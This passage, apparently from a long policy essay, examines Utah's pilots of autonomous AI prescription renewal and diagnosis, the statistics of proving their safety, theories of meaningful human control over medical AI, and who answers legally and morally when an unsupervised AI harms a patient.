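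The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials refused to suspend the pilot, because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also invited the board to review the data and future proposals, but noted that the board's role was advisory.

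This answers the demand for immediate suspension well, but not the board's main concern, which was renewals that no clinician reassesses. The officials promised that Doctronic would have to show "consistent safety" before the second phase, but did not say how much safety was enough.

The board's description of a refill is also more thorough than much ordinary practice. According to the May memo, clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual attention, and Utah pharmacists may already supply up to 30 days of some medicines in an emergency without contacting the prescriber. These comparisons have limits, which the memo also describes. A local pharmacist may know the patient, and past test results matter most in long-term illness.

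The memo describes three options for giving the AI those results. The strictest would have required access to the patient's health record or, failing that, a free video appointment. The office chose instead to have Doctronic recommend one or the other and record why patients decline. A strict rule could have excluded many people, since an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider. The office also argued that requiring access would add little safety because physicians were reviewing every renewal in the first phase. That argument no longer applies once the second phase begins, so the office should reconsider its choice before then.

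The board has gained influence since its letter, and its members now have a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on new proposals. Other critics, including the American College of Physicians, object to the later phases in principle. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, complains that phased designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". This is true, but staged autonomy is meant to do that, so the complaint is strong only if the early phases provide too little evidence to justify the later ones.

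### The October 2026 pilots

Nolla Health's pilot gives its AI the most autonomy of the three that Utah announced in October 2026, because the AI diagnoses a condition and starts treatment. The AI uses photographs of the face and structured questions, and it prescribes only creams and gels. Yet the pilot's first two stages cover 100 and 500 patients, compared with 250 and 1,000 in Doctronic's original agreement.

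Nolla told ASCO AI in Oncology that licensed clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. This company-supplied figure doesn't cover what happened in the remaining cases. The creams are unlikely to cause serious harm. A worse error would be to mistake another skin disease for acne and delay the right treatment, and a physician looking at the same photograph might not notice the mistake.

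In the other two pilots, August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise and care plans for women. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, pointed out that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The state's AI office says its agreements do not change the FDA's authority. Passing Utah's stages would therefore not establish that a system may operate under federal law.

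Utah has improved at least one term since the Doctronic agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts Nolla's 12 months when patients can first use the product, so preparation does not reduce the time for collecting evidence.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an AI causes serious harm in a proportion p of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no serious harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

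(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the cumulative number of patients at the end of each Utah phase, and to a much larger group.

| Cases without serious harm | Highest plausible rate | Serious harms at that rate in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, stage 1) | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 (Doctronic, original phase 1) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
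| 600 (Nolla, stage 2) | 0.5% | 500 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, original phase 2) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rates are probably much lower, especially for acne creams. But a regulator who wants to rule out a serious harm rate above one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 cases with no serious harm. If one serious harm occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 cases. The phases can therefore detect frequent serious harm but not rare serious harm.

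Even these limits are too optimistic for the Utah pilots, because a clean record in the first phase reflects the reviewers' work as well as the AI's. To estimate how the AI would perform alone, evaluators have to count every dangerous renewal it recommended, whether or not the reviewers caught it.

After that phase, the problem is detecting harm. Doctronic must report bad outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who bleeds internally may go to a hospital that does not know of the company. If only half of serious harms are discovered, the upper limit doubles, to about 0.48% after 1,250 cases. The state could reduce this problem by checking hospital and death records for everyone who received a renewal.

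The change from counting patients to counting prescriptions adds another difficulty. Doctronic reports heavy repeat use, and ten renewals for one person provide less information than ten for different people. Common drugs will also dominate each group. A group of heart medicines could reach 250 prescriptions almost entirely through two or three popular blood-pressure tablets, with hardly any renewals of the rarer drugs.

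Tests that require a minimum rate of agreement with physicians are uncertain for similar reasons. If the system must score above 98% on a set of 250 requests, one that physicians agree with 97% of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of passing. The test also counts every disagreement equally, so a system could pass with four potentially fatal errors and fail with five trivial ones.

Defenders of the pilots can fairly ask why an AI should meet a standard of one serious harm in 10,000 if nobody holds doctors to it. If ordinary renewals seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 AI renewals without serious harm would be enough to show that the AI was no worse. But nobody has measured the ordinary rate for these patients, and comparing two rare risks directly takes far more patients. A study would need roughly 235,000 in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase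 from one serious harm in 10,000 to two.

A regulator could let the number of patients grow in proportion to the evidence, since waiting for certainty before every step would keep some useful systems under prior review for years. After n cases without serious harm, the next n should on average contain no more than about three serious harms, even at the highest plausible rate. Starting from 1,250 cases and doubling the total each time, a service would pass 30,000 after five steps, with physicians reviewing its decisions afterwards throughout. Someone still has to decide whether three serious harms is an acceptable risk, and for which patients. That may be too many for blood thinners, though it is probably far more than acne creams would cause.

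### Making each stage depend on evidence

Regulators need to set the criteria for each stage before they see the results. The Utah Office of AI Policy says pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule" and that an AI must ordinarily reach a numeric agreement rate before moving to the next stage. Doctronic's original agreement did not meet that standard because its benchmark had no number, so the company could not fail it. The state later made the criteria stricter, but an office that can tighten the terms during a pilot could also loosen them under commercial pressure. Useful criteria would include a maximum rate of dangerous recommendations, a minimum number of cases for each higher-risk drug, and a limit on unnecessary refusals, since an AI could otherwise look safe by refusing almost everybody.

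The people who measure performance should not work for the company. Doctronic's own physicians produced the first five months of results. In March 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. Utah has since started an independent evaluation and will require outside evaluators to vet new proposals. Nolla's agreement goes further by letting state-approved auditors receive de-identified patient data for statistical checks. But to find out whether patients later went to hospital, someone would have to link their data to hospital records before removing the names.

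Independent reviewers would also be more useful if they had information that the AI lacked. A panel could obtain the full health records of patients in 300 renewals and judge each case without seeing the AI's decision. The records would expose errors that a physician reading only the chatbot's exchange with the patient could not have noticed, and hiding the AI's decision would avoid automation bias.

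Every significant change to the software should lead to a new test. Doctronic's proposal describes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and updating its guidelines regularly, but it doesn't require the company to repeat any phase after an update. Repeating every phase would be wasteful. If a new version changes its decision in 3% of 10,000 stored cases, physicians can concentrate on those 300. But stored cases are a poor test of how the AI interviews patients, because a new version may ask different questions and get different answers. The AI should therefore return to prior review for a while after a change to how it interviews patients. It should also return to prior review when it is given permission to renew a new type of drug.

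The decision to restore review should follow a rule set in advance rather than depend on officials noticing a scandal. Utah can end any of its agreements at any time, but officials may hesitate to take a step as drastic as cancelling a whole service. A more usable rule would return one group of drugs to prior review after a confirmed serious harm, or when the rate of dangerous recommendations passes a set limit. The removal of flecainide after clinicians warned about it showed that the state can act on a single drug.

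Such a rule also needs enough data to trigger it. Suppose an AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update makes 1% of them dangerous. A random 5% sample contains 50 renewals and has about a 40% chance of including at least one dangerous one. A 10% sample has a 63% chance. Reviewers would do better to check every renewal of the riskiest drugs and fewer of the others, and to go back to checking everything for a few weeks after each update.

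Restoring review also requires enough physicians. For a service that handles 1,000 renewals a day, checking each one for two minutes would take about 33 hours of physician time daily. A company that dismissed its reviewers when the AI became autonomous could not rehire them immediately and would have to stop renewing prescriptions. Regulators should therefore require companies to keep reviewers in reserve, or at least to have a plan for patients whose tablets are about to run out. In Utah, the pharmacists' emergency supply could cover many of these patients for up to 30 days.

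Under staged autonomy, autonomous retinal screening can continue as long as each new version passes a fresh test and specialists keep checking a sample of its results. Doctronic's prescription renewals should be reviewed before they are issued until independent evaluators have measured how often the AI makes dangerous recommendations. Review should then move to after they are issued, one drug group at a time. In septic shock, an AI could begin by making recommendations that staff record but do not follow, and later advise staff. Unsupervised dosing would not be a safe next step, because review after the fact would come too late.

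## Meaningful human control without constant review

An AI that has passed every stage of supervision may renew prescriptions or read retinal photographs without anyone approving each result. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that people can control a system without approving its individual actions, as long as it responds to the right human reasons and somebody who understands it accepts responsibility for what it does.

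### A theory from the debate on weapons

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Critics feared such weapons would fail to tell civilians from combatants, and that nobody would be held responsible when they killed the wrong people. Some thought it wrong for any machine to decide who dies, however accurate. Article 36, a British campaign group, argued that people must keep meaningful control over the use of force. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle, but nobody had explained in detail what it required of a weapon's designers.

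In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their account of meaningful human control on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action only if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, a man with severe agoraphobia may see good reason to go outside and help an injured stranger, yet be unable to do it. He is not to blame, because his behaviour doesn't respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both conditions to it.

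Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether it meets this condition depends on what it would do if circumstances were different. One image classifier told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the animal. High accuracy on past cases therefore does not establish tracking. The system need not respond perfectly, and how reliable it must be depends on its purpose.

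Tracing requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others can justifiably hold them responsible for it. The choice that makes someone responsible may come long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink.

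The tracing condition requires the same person to understand a system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while its commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. Nobody then meets the condition, which leaves a responsibility gap.

### Approval without control, and control without approval

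Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, quoting two earlier writers on weapons, warn that a person in the loop may do no more than push a button "in a reflex when a light goes on". For example, a physician might approve an AI chatbot's prescription renewals from short summaries. If a patient on blood-pressure tablets has started fainting, but the chatbot never asks about fainting and the summary doesn't mention it, the physician will approve the renewal as if the patient were well. The decision doesn't depend on the most important fact in the case, so it fails the tracking condition.

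It may also fail the tracing condition. The physician has never seen the chatbot's test results and assumes it asks about fainting. The engineers know it doesn't, but assume the physician will notice. The physician's name is on the prescription, but nobody both understands the weakness and accepts responsibility for it.

A service with no approval step could satisfy both conditions, even if its supervising physician never saw most of the patients' requests. The physician would decide which drugs the AI may renew and which answers or missing blood tests should stop a renewal. Testers would confirm that the AI does stop in those cases. The physician would also have studied the AI's remaining errors, be able to withdraw a drug the same day, and accept responsibility for every renewal.

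Similarly, in aviation, pilots normally defer to an automatic avoidance system when two aircraft are about to collide, because there is no time to deliberate. They exercise much of their control beforehand, by checking that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. They depend on engineers and inspectors for this, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that designers must make such checks feasible. Likewise, a physician could not take proper responsibility for an AI whose manufacturer kept its failure rates secret.

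People can also gain control by simplifying the system's surroundings. A car that cannot drive safely around cyclists may still be under control in a lane that cyclists never enter. Excluding patients whom an AI handles badly works the same way, so conditional autonomy can strengthen control as well as accuracy.

Control does not guarantee good results, however, so evidence of control cannot replace evidence that patients benefit. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is to blame because they control the weapon. Likewise, a hospital could fully control an AI that sends patients home too early to free up beds.

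### Clinical accounts of control

*Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making* (Braun, Hummel and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to software that advises clinicians. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) identifies three elements in that account: the law needs an accountable human in the loop, people should have a say in who uses their data and for what purpose, and clinicians should decide when to defer to the AI and when to follow their own judgement.

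The data element extends control to people who never operate the system. The deference element matters for AI autonomy because a clinician with good grounds for following a more accurate system is still exercising control. But Pozzi and Santoni de Sio object that the account is too general to show whether clinicians in a particular hospital are in control. The account also assumes that a clinician stands between the AI and the patient, so it offers little guidance for services where no clinician does.

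In *Outgrowing the infancy?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun summarise their systematic review of meaningful human control in healthcare. They found that few researchers had worked out how to apply the concept to a specific medical use. Healthcare also involves more parties than the debate on weapons usually considers, including nurses, patients and relatives, whose values may differ.

Hille and colleagues propose dividing meaningful human control (MHC) into enabling, enacting and evaluating it. In a prescription service, this could mean giving the supervising physician the AI's test results, letting them suspend renewals of a drug, and later checking whether they suspended renewals when they should have. The division is useful because a service can easily provide an override button and neglect the rest. Hille and colleagues also warn of "MHC-washing", in which a company uses the label without changing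 anything.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio examine how power can undermine control even when a clinician makes the final decision. Their example is NarxCare, a US system that scores patients' risk of opioid addiction or misuse. Its workings are not fully public, but the factors reportedly include a criminal record, a history of sexual assault and long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy, which people in rural areas often have to make for ordinary care. In one study they cite, 20% of the patients flagged for apparently shopping around for doctors and pharmacies had cancer.

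Doctors are formally allowed to ignore the score, but those who prescribe opioids to a high-risk patient can face legal liability and even lose their licence. When patients dispute a score, doctors may disbelieve them because of that score. One woman with endometriosis left hospital with no chance to explain her high score, which turned out to count medicine for her pet. After enough such encounters, patients may lose confidence in what they know about their own illness, or keep quiet because they expect nobody to listen.

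Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that tracking requires fair conditions for patients and clinicians to contribute what they know, because a system cannot respond to reasons that never reach it. Their only case is one American system, and they rely on other people's reports of its effects, so it cannot show how common the problem is, but it does show that a legal right to override an AI may be of little use. They also accept that a patient's account may matter less in radiology. Retinal screening is probably similar, whereas a safe prescription renewal often depends on what the patient says.

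In a footnote, they add that physicians must hold meaningful control, because someone more remote, such as a lawmaker, cannot answer for the particular responsibilities of medical practice. This requirement is stricter than the 2018 account, under which a designer could satisfy the tracing condition, and it counts against a service run only by engineers. It is less clear whether it rules out a service whose supervising physician does not see each patient, since that physician knows far more about the treatment than a lawmaker.

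### The internal morality of medicine

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for a much more demanding idea. It draws on the medical ethicists Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, who held that medicine has an internal morality, meaning duties that follow from its purpose of serving the sick person's good. Clinicians take on those duties through what Pellegrino called the "act of profession", a public commitment to use their skill for the patient.

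On this view, a clinician must answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help answer the first two. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that the third requires practical wisdom, because the answer depends on the patient's values and circumstances as well as the evidence. It also requires someone who can respond to the patient's suffering and take responsibility for the choice, and they argue that AI can do neither.

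They set out five requirements to protect the clinician's role.

| Requirement | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Primacy of clinical judgement | Clinicians can reject any recommendation that conflicts with the patient's values, the context or their own assessment |
| No forced automation | The software and the hospital do not make it harder to reject a recommendation than to accept it |
| Traceability and explainability | Clinicians know enough about how the AI works and fails to judge whether its output fits the patient |
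| Transparency towards patients | Patients know when AI is involved, what it is for and where it may go wrong |
| Clinical authority over tools | Clinicians choose which of the hospital's available tools to use in each case |

Clinical judgement comes first because the other protections would achieve little without it. If clinicians cannot refuse an AI's recommendation, they cannot fairly be held accountable for the result, and explaining the AI's weaknesses to them would not help the patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that clinicians should use a tool that reduces errors, but argue that its accuracy creates a duty to consult the tool but not to defer to it, because the most probable diagnosis or the treatment that works best on average may not determine what is right for a particular patient.

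These requirements go further than the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, under which a hospital could still discourage overrides by demanding extra paperwork for each one. Omeljančiuk and colleagues would forbid this. They would also reject all three test cases if no clinician judged the individual patient. They say an AI's finding should not determine the diagnosis by itself, even in image analysis.

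Omeljančiuk and colleagues' argument is strongest for decisions like whether a patient with advanced cancer should have another round of chemotherapy, and weaker for routine tasks. An AI cannot bear moral responsibility, but this does not show that a responsible person must judge every case as it arises, because a physician can also exercise judgement in deciding which cases the AI may handle. They could reply that no physician can foresee what will matter to each patient. This is a good reason to let patients reach a doctor easily, but a weak reason to review every prescription renewal if the reviewer reads only a summary and never speaks to the patient.

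They also acknowledge that clinicians get tired, make mistakes and have biases, but argue that AI does not remove these weaknesses, which reappear as automation bias. That is a reason to worry about clinicians working with AI, but it does not support requiring prior review of a system that works safely alone. If anything, it suggests that prior review protects patients less.

### What physicians' authority is for

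Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, argue instead that physicians have the authority to decide because general rules cannot cover every patient's circumstances, and a doctor who can depart from the rules may serve the patient better. Patients may make unreasonable choices because the lives affected are their own, but physicians have no such freedom in treating other people.

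If physicians have decision-making authority in order to serve patients, anything that serves patients better can justify limiting that authority. Funer and Wiesing accept this conclusion. They write that physicians may not ignore an AI that serves a patient better, although they may reject its recommendation when they have arguments that it is wrong for the individual case. They also think physicians still need decision-making authority because current AI has limitations.

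Physicians have that authority in practice only if they have enough information about the AI, are able to combine its output with the patient's wishes, and are free to depart from that output without penalty. A NarxCare user who fears losing their licence lacks that freedom, and a doctor with 30 seconds per case may lack it too.

Funer and Wiesing's conclusion that physicians still need this authority is open to revision, because they were writing about the AI systems that supported doctors in 2024. Suppose an AI acting alone renews a certain drug more safely than physicians do, with or without the AI's help, and respects patients' wishes at least as well. By Funer and Wiesing's reasoning, physicians would then have no claim to approve each renewal of that drug. They would keep their authority over other drugs and over patients the AI cannot handle.

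Physicians' right to overrule the AI in individual cases would also be in doubt. If overrides based on plausible arguments do more harm than good on average, that right no longer serves its purpose. A regulator could then allow only overrides based on information the AI lacked, such as a recent fall that the patient mentioned only to a nurse. Physicians could still refuse, on grounds of conscience, to take part in treatments such as abortion. Funer and Wiesing treat this as a separate, personal freedom that AI does not affect.

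Followers of Pellegrino would object that the comparison omits part of the good of medicine: being cared for by a person who has promised to help, which an AI cannot provide however safely it prescribes. Such care may matter when a patient receives a frightening diagnosis, but it is hard to believe that it matters for every antihistamine renewal, and many patients might gladly give it up for faster service.

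### Questions for a service to answer

Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, tries to turn tracking and tracing into a practical procedure in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025). He first lists everyone who can influence a system, from those close to its operation, such as the user or a remote supervisor, to those further away, such as designers and regulators. He then considers whether each has the knowledge and ability to exert control, whether the system's behaviour fits human reasons, and how people will correct it when it doesn't.

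In his own healthcare example, physicians approve AI diagnoses before treatment. But the procedure does not require this, because a remote supervisor or a regulator can also exert control. The procedure leads to five questions that a regulator could ask any clinical service.

| Question | Retinal screening | Prescription renewal | Treatment strategy in septic shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should change the decision? | Signs of disease, a blurred image, sudden loss of sight | Side effects, test results, pregnancy, a wish to stop | Response to treatment, organ damage, limits the patient has set |
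| Does the output change when it should? | For what the image shows; staff must ask about symptoms | Only for facts the AI asks about or looks up | Only for facts that enter its calculation |
| Who understands the system and accepts responsibility? | The programme's medical lead | The physician who sets the protocol, if they know how the AI fails | Nobody can yet know its effects well enough |
| Can that person act before lasting harm? | Usually | Usually, for lower-risk drugs | Only if at the bedside |
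| Who corrects the system after an error? | The programme and manufacturer | The company, supervising physician and state | Researchers, before any unsupervised use |

Testers can alter one fact at a time and check whether the output changes. They could take 300 stored requests for drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy, add a pregnancy to each and run them again. If the AI still renews the drug in six of the altered cases, it fails to account for pregnancy 2% of the time. Physicians can take the same test for comparison. Changing something irrelevant, such as the patient's name, should not change the output. These tests cover only the reasons somebody thought to include, and Calvert admits that tracking is harder to capture than tracing.

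The boundaries of the service need testing as well. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on designing for tracking and tracing, proposes that every AI system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets out where it may properly act, and should stay within it. A retinal system's domain might exclude people with other eye diseases. Testers could submit photographs from these patients and count how many the system rejects.

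The responsible physician's name on each AI-issued refill in Utah satisfies the tracing condition only if that physician can answer questions such as which patients the AI is most likely to harm and what would make the physician suspend it. A regulator could ask these questions in an interview. Utah's removal of flecainide from Doctronic's list shows that people not directly involved in an individual prescription can correct a service.

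The AI Clinician, the experimental system for septic shock, illustrates a failure of tracking. It suggests the same dose for any two patients it puts in the same category, even if one has asked doctors to avoid aggressive treatment. A clinician can take that request into account, but if the AI acted alone, the request would not affect the dose.

Autonomous retinal screening can be under meaningful human control if a medical lead understands its errors and staff ask about urgent symptoms. Prescription renewal without prior review could also meet this standard, but only for drugs where the AI has the information it needs and the supervising physician knows how it fails. An AI that sets the treatment strategy in septic shock does not meet it, although a closed-loop system can if a clinician chooses the blood pressure target and staff watch while the system maintains it.

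### Too vague to set a level?

Critics have complained since the debate on weapons that meaningful human control is too vague a concept to apply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave several terms open, including which reasons are relevant and how often the system must respond to them. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, adds that current accounts are ambiguous, and tries to resolve the ambiguity so that designers can use them more easily. It is certainly unclear whether a system must track good reasons or simply the reasons of whoever deploys it. The commander's unlawful attack counts as controlled only if the deployer's reasons are enough.

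Calvert replies that the concept's breadth is a strength because each field can fill in the details. That is reasonable for a general theory, but regulators still have to choose the details, and the theory gives them little help. For example, they can't use tracking to decide whether it is acceptable for an AI to miss a pregnancy in 2% of cases. Nor can they use the two conditions to choose between daily and weekly retrospective review if a service could satisfy both conditions with either.

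The concept works better as a minimum requirement. *Meaningful human control* proposes four properties and treats them as necessary but not sufficient. A system that completely lacks one of them is not under meaningful human control, and improving any of them gives people more control. A regulator can therefore reject a service in which nobody both understands the AI and accepts responsibility, without knowing exactly how much control would be enough. For the remaining services, the regulator has to set the level of autonomy by comparing risks and benefits.

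### Whose reasons?

Another objection is that an AI cannot respond to everyone's reasons when people want different things. For example, a woman may want her antidepressant renewed without questions about her mood, while the supervising physician wants the AI to ask about suicidal thoughts, and the company wants fewer cases to go to a doctor because each one costs money.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which norms the system should follow. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio say the system should ideally respond to the reasons of all the relevant people, but they warn that the reasons of powerful people can be mistaken for the relevant ones. With NarxCare, a fall in opioid prescriptions could count as success regardless of what happened to the patients who lost their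 medicine.

Part of the conflict disappears if each party decides only what is properly theirs to decide. The patient decides whether to take the drug, the physician decides when a renewal is medically acceptable, and the company organises the service within those limits. The AI would then ask about suicidal thoughts, and the woman could decline to answer and see a doctor instead. Saving the company money would not justify skipping the question. However, this division comes from medical ethics and does not follow from tracking and tracing alone.

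It also leaves some conflicts unresolved. A hospital may want to limit a doctor's time with one patient because others are waiting, which is a much better reason than profit. Funer and Wiesing agree that fair use of scarce resources can justify restricting a doctor's discretion, but they do not explore this further.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues propose a clearer rule, that an institutional or technical demand must give way if it would prevent a clinician from acting as a moral agent towards the patient. This would protect a doctor whom a hospital penalises for overriding an AI. But they hold that a patient's right to refuse treatment does not include limiting the clinician's choice of tools, so a doctor may be allowed to use AI even if the patient objects.

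Designers must settle these conflicts, because the software will do something in every case. A service should therefore publish whose reasons take priority on each kind of question, and test the AI on cases where patient, clinician and hospital disagree. Otherwise the company that writes the software will decide whose reasons take priority, and patients may never know.

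## Who answers for harm when no clinician reviewed the decision

Even a well-controlled service will injure some patients. Suppose a 72-year-old woman takes a blood thinner to prevent strokes and asks an AI to renew her prescription. She says she has had no bleeding, but mentions that her stools have turned black, which can be a sign of bleeding in the gut. The AI misses this sign and renews the prescription. No clinician checks the decision, and a week later she is in hospital with a severe bleed.

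Responsibility for the harm can be causal, moral or legal. Causal responsibility covers everything that contributed to the harm, including the AI's renewal, the drug, an undiagnosed ulcer and the company's decision to launch the service. Moral responsibility falls on whoever deserves blame or owes the patient an answer, and legal responsibility on whoever must pay damages or face a penalty. Software can cause an injury without deserving blame, and an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if the employer did nothing wrong.

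### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible, because nobody had enough knowledge or control. The idea comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). With ordinary products, Matthias argues, responsibility follows control. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because they knew how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. He thinks machines that learn break this pattern:

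1. People are responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. Nobody can fully predict or inspect the behaviour of a machine that learns.
3. Expert supervision of many such machines is impossible or too expensive.
4. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

It follows that nobody is justly responsible for some of the harm these machines do.

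The first premise is plausible as a claim about blame, because it would be unfair to blame a doctor who never saw the woman's message and had no reason to expect the AI to misread it. It is much less plausible as a claim about compensation, which the law can require from people who did nothing wrong. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, so his argument seems to show more than it does.

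The second premise is true of the individual error but not of the risk. The company could not have known that its AI would fail this woman, but it could have known that some patients describe bleeding without using the word, and it could have tested the AI on hundreds of invented examples. Matthias objects that a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error, so it cannot determine who is responsible. But drug manufacturers cannot predict which patients will suffer a known side effect either, and we still expect them to test for it and warn about it. Matthias was also writing about machines that keep learning during use, and a prescribing system that changes only when the company updates it is easier to test.

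The third premise fails in this case, since physicians reviewed every Doctronic renewal for at least the first seven months of Utah's pilot. If those reviews stop, whoever stops them should be able to justify the decision. The fourth premise is also weak for a patient who could have asked her own doctor. Both premises are stronger for Matthias's medical example, a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no experienced pathologist.

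Whether the blood thinner case leaves a gap in responsibility therefore depends on why the AI missed the warning. If nobody thought to test whether the AI recognized black stools as a sign of bleeding, the company was careless, and perhaps the physician who set the protocol was too. If testers found the weakness and the company launched anyway, it knowingly took the risk. Nobody is to blame only if the testing was thorough and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the error.

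Even then, other kinds of responsibility can remain. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that distinguishes five gaps. After a harm, there may be nobody to account for it publicly, nobody to blame or nobody to pay. Before it, nobody may have a duty to prevent it, or nobody may be disposed to take responsibility for the machine. In the blood thinner case, there is nobody to blame, but the other four gaps need not exist. The philosopher Daniel Tigard, whose work Danaher also discusses, argues that if nobody is a fitting target for blame, the demand for someone to blame is mistaken, so he would not call this a gap.

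### Blame placed on the reviewer

Requiring a clinician to approve each renewal seems to close the responsibility gap, because a person then always makes the final decision. Matthias rejects this solution for his cancer program, arguing that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to check it. But checking can take much less time than doing the work. A more serious problem is that the reviewer may be responsible only in name.

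Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians could absorb legal liability much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. In their example, an AI recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The recommendation makes the doctor doubt their own assessment, and the doctor doesn't know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups. Yet guidance for England's health service says that a professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

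Lawton and colleagues explain why an injured patient in England would probably sue the clinician. A negligence claim against a clinician is familiar and relatively cheap, whereas a product liability claim requires the patient to find and prove a defect in software that few people understand. Software sold without hardware does not appear to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The clinician's employer usually pays, but only once the patient shows that the clinician was at fault. The clinician can seek a contribution from the developer, unless a contract rules this out.

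This is a legal argument, and Lawton and colleagues give no count of clinicians who have lost such cases. But there is some evidence that people would hold the doctor responsible first. The American College of Radiology's *Who Is Responsible and Liable* cites a survey in which 66.0% of the public and 57.3% of physicians said the physician should be responsible for an AI's error. Marks & Clerk's *Doctors, bots and the buck* quotes a warning from Medical Protection, which defends doctors against negligence claims, that doctors could face allegations for rejecting good AI advice as well as for following bad advice.

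The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The best-known example is the safety driver of a self-driving Uber test car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to Brand (2026), in *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice*. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The example is imperfect because investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person to stay alert through hours in which almost nothing happened.

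A reviewer deserves blame only if they had the time, information and power to prevent the harm. A doctor who reads that a patient has black stools and approves the prescription renewal anyway has failed the patient. But if the doctor had only 30 seconds and a summary that omitted the symptom, the blame belongs to whoever designed the summary and set the pace.

This danger remains when clinicians no longer review decisions beforehand. In Utah, a physician who only set the protocol still has their name on each refill, and could be blamed for thousands of decisions they never saw. It is fair to hold that physician responsible if the protocol left out a question it should have included, but not if the AI asked the question and misread the answer.

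### Liability for the company that builds the AI

Another approach is to make whoever gives the AI its autonomy accept the liability. Michael Abramoff, an ophthalmologist who developed the first autonomous retinal screening system authorised by the FDA, thinks the company that created the AI should be liable. *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images* (Abramoff, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) defines an AI as assistive if a clinician makes the final decision and carries liability for the AI's performance, and as autonomous if the AI makes the final decision and its creator carries that liability.

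Abramoff reasons that a primary-care doctor who uses the system is outsourcing the eye exam, Robeznieks reports in *4 essentials to develop a successful health care AI solution*. The doctor usually cannot read the photograph well enough to check the result. The company knows how it tested the system, profits from each exam and can correct a fault for every patient. The American Medical Association has adopted the same position. Its policy states that developers of autonomous clinical AI "must accept this liability", according to Nashville Medical News' *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*. The policy also assigns all applicable liability to anyone who requires doctors to use an AI. This second rule would not apply to Utah, because the state permits AI renewals but does not require them.

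Abramoff has a financial interest in the company, though his position exposes it to claims. That position may also help sales, since doctors are more willing to use a system if they won't have to pay for its mistakes. But neither a company's promise nor a medical association's policy binds a court. Defining autonomy by who is liable also gives other companies a reason not to call their products autonomous. A company could add a clinician who clicks "approve", call the product assistive and leave that clinician liable.

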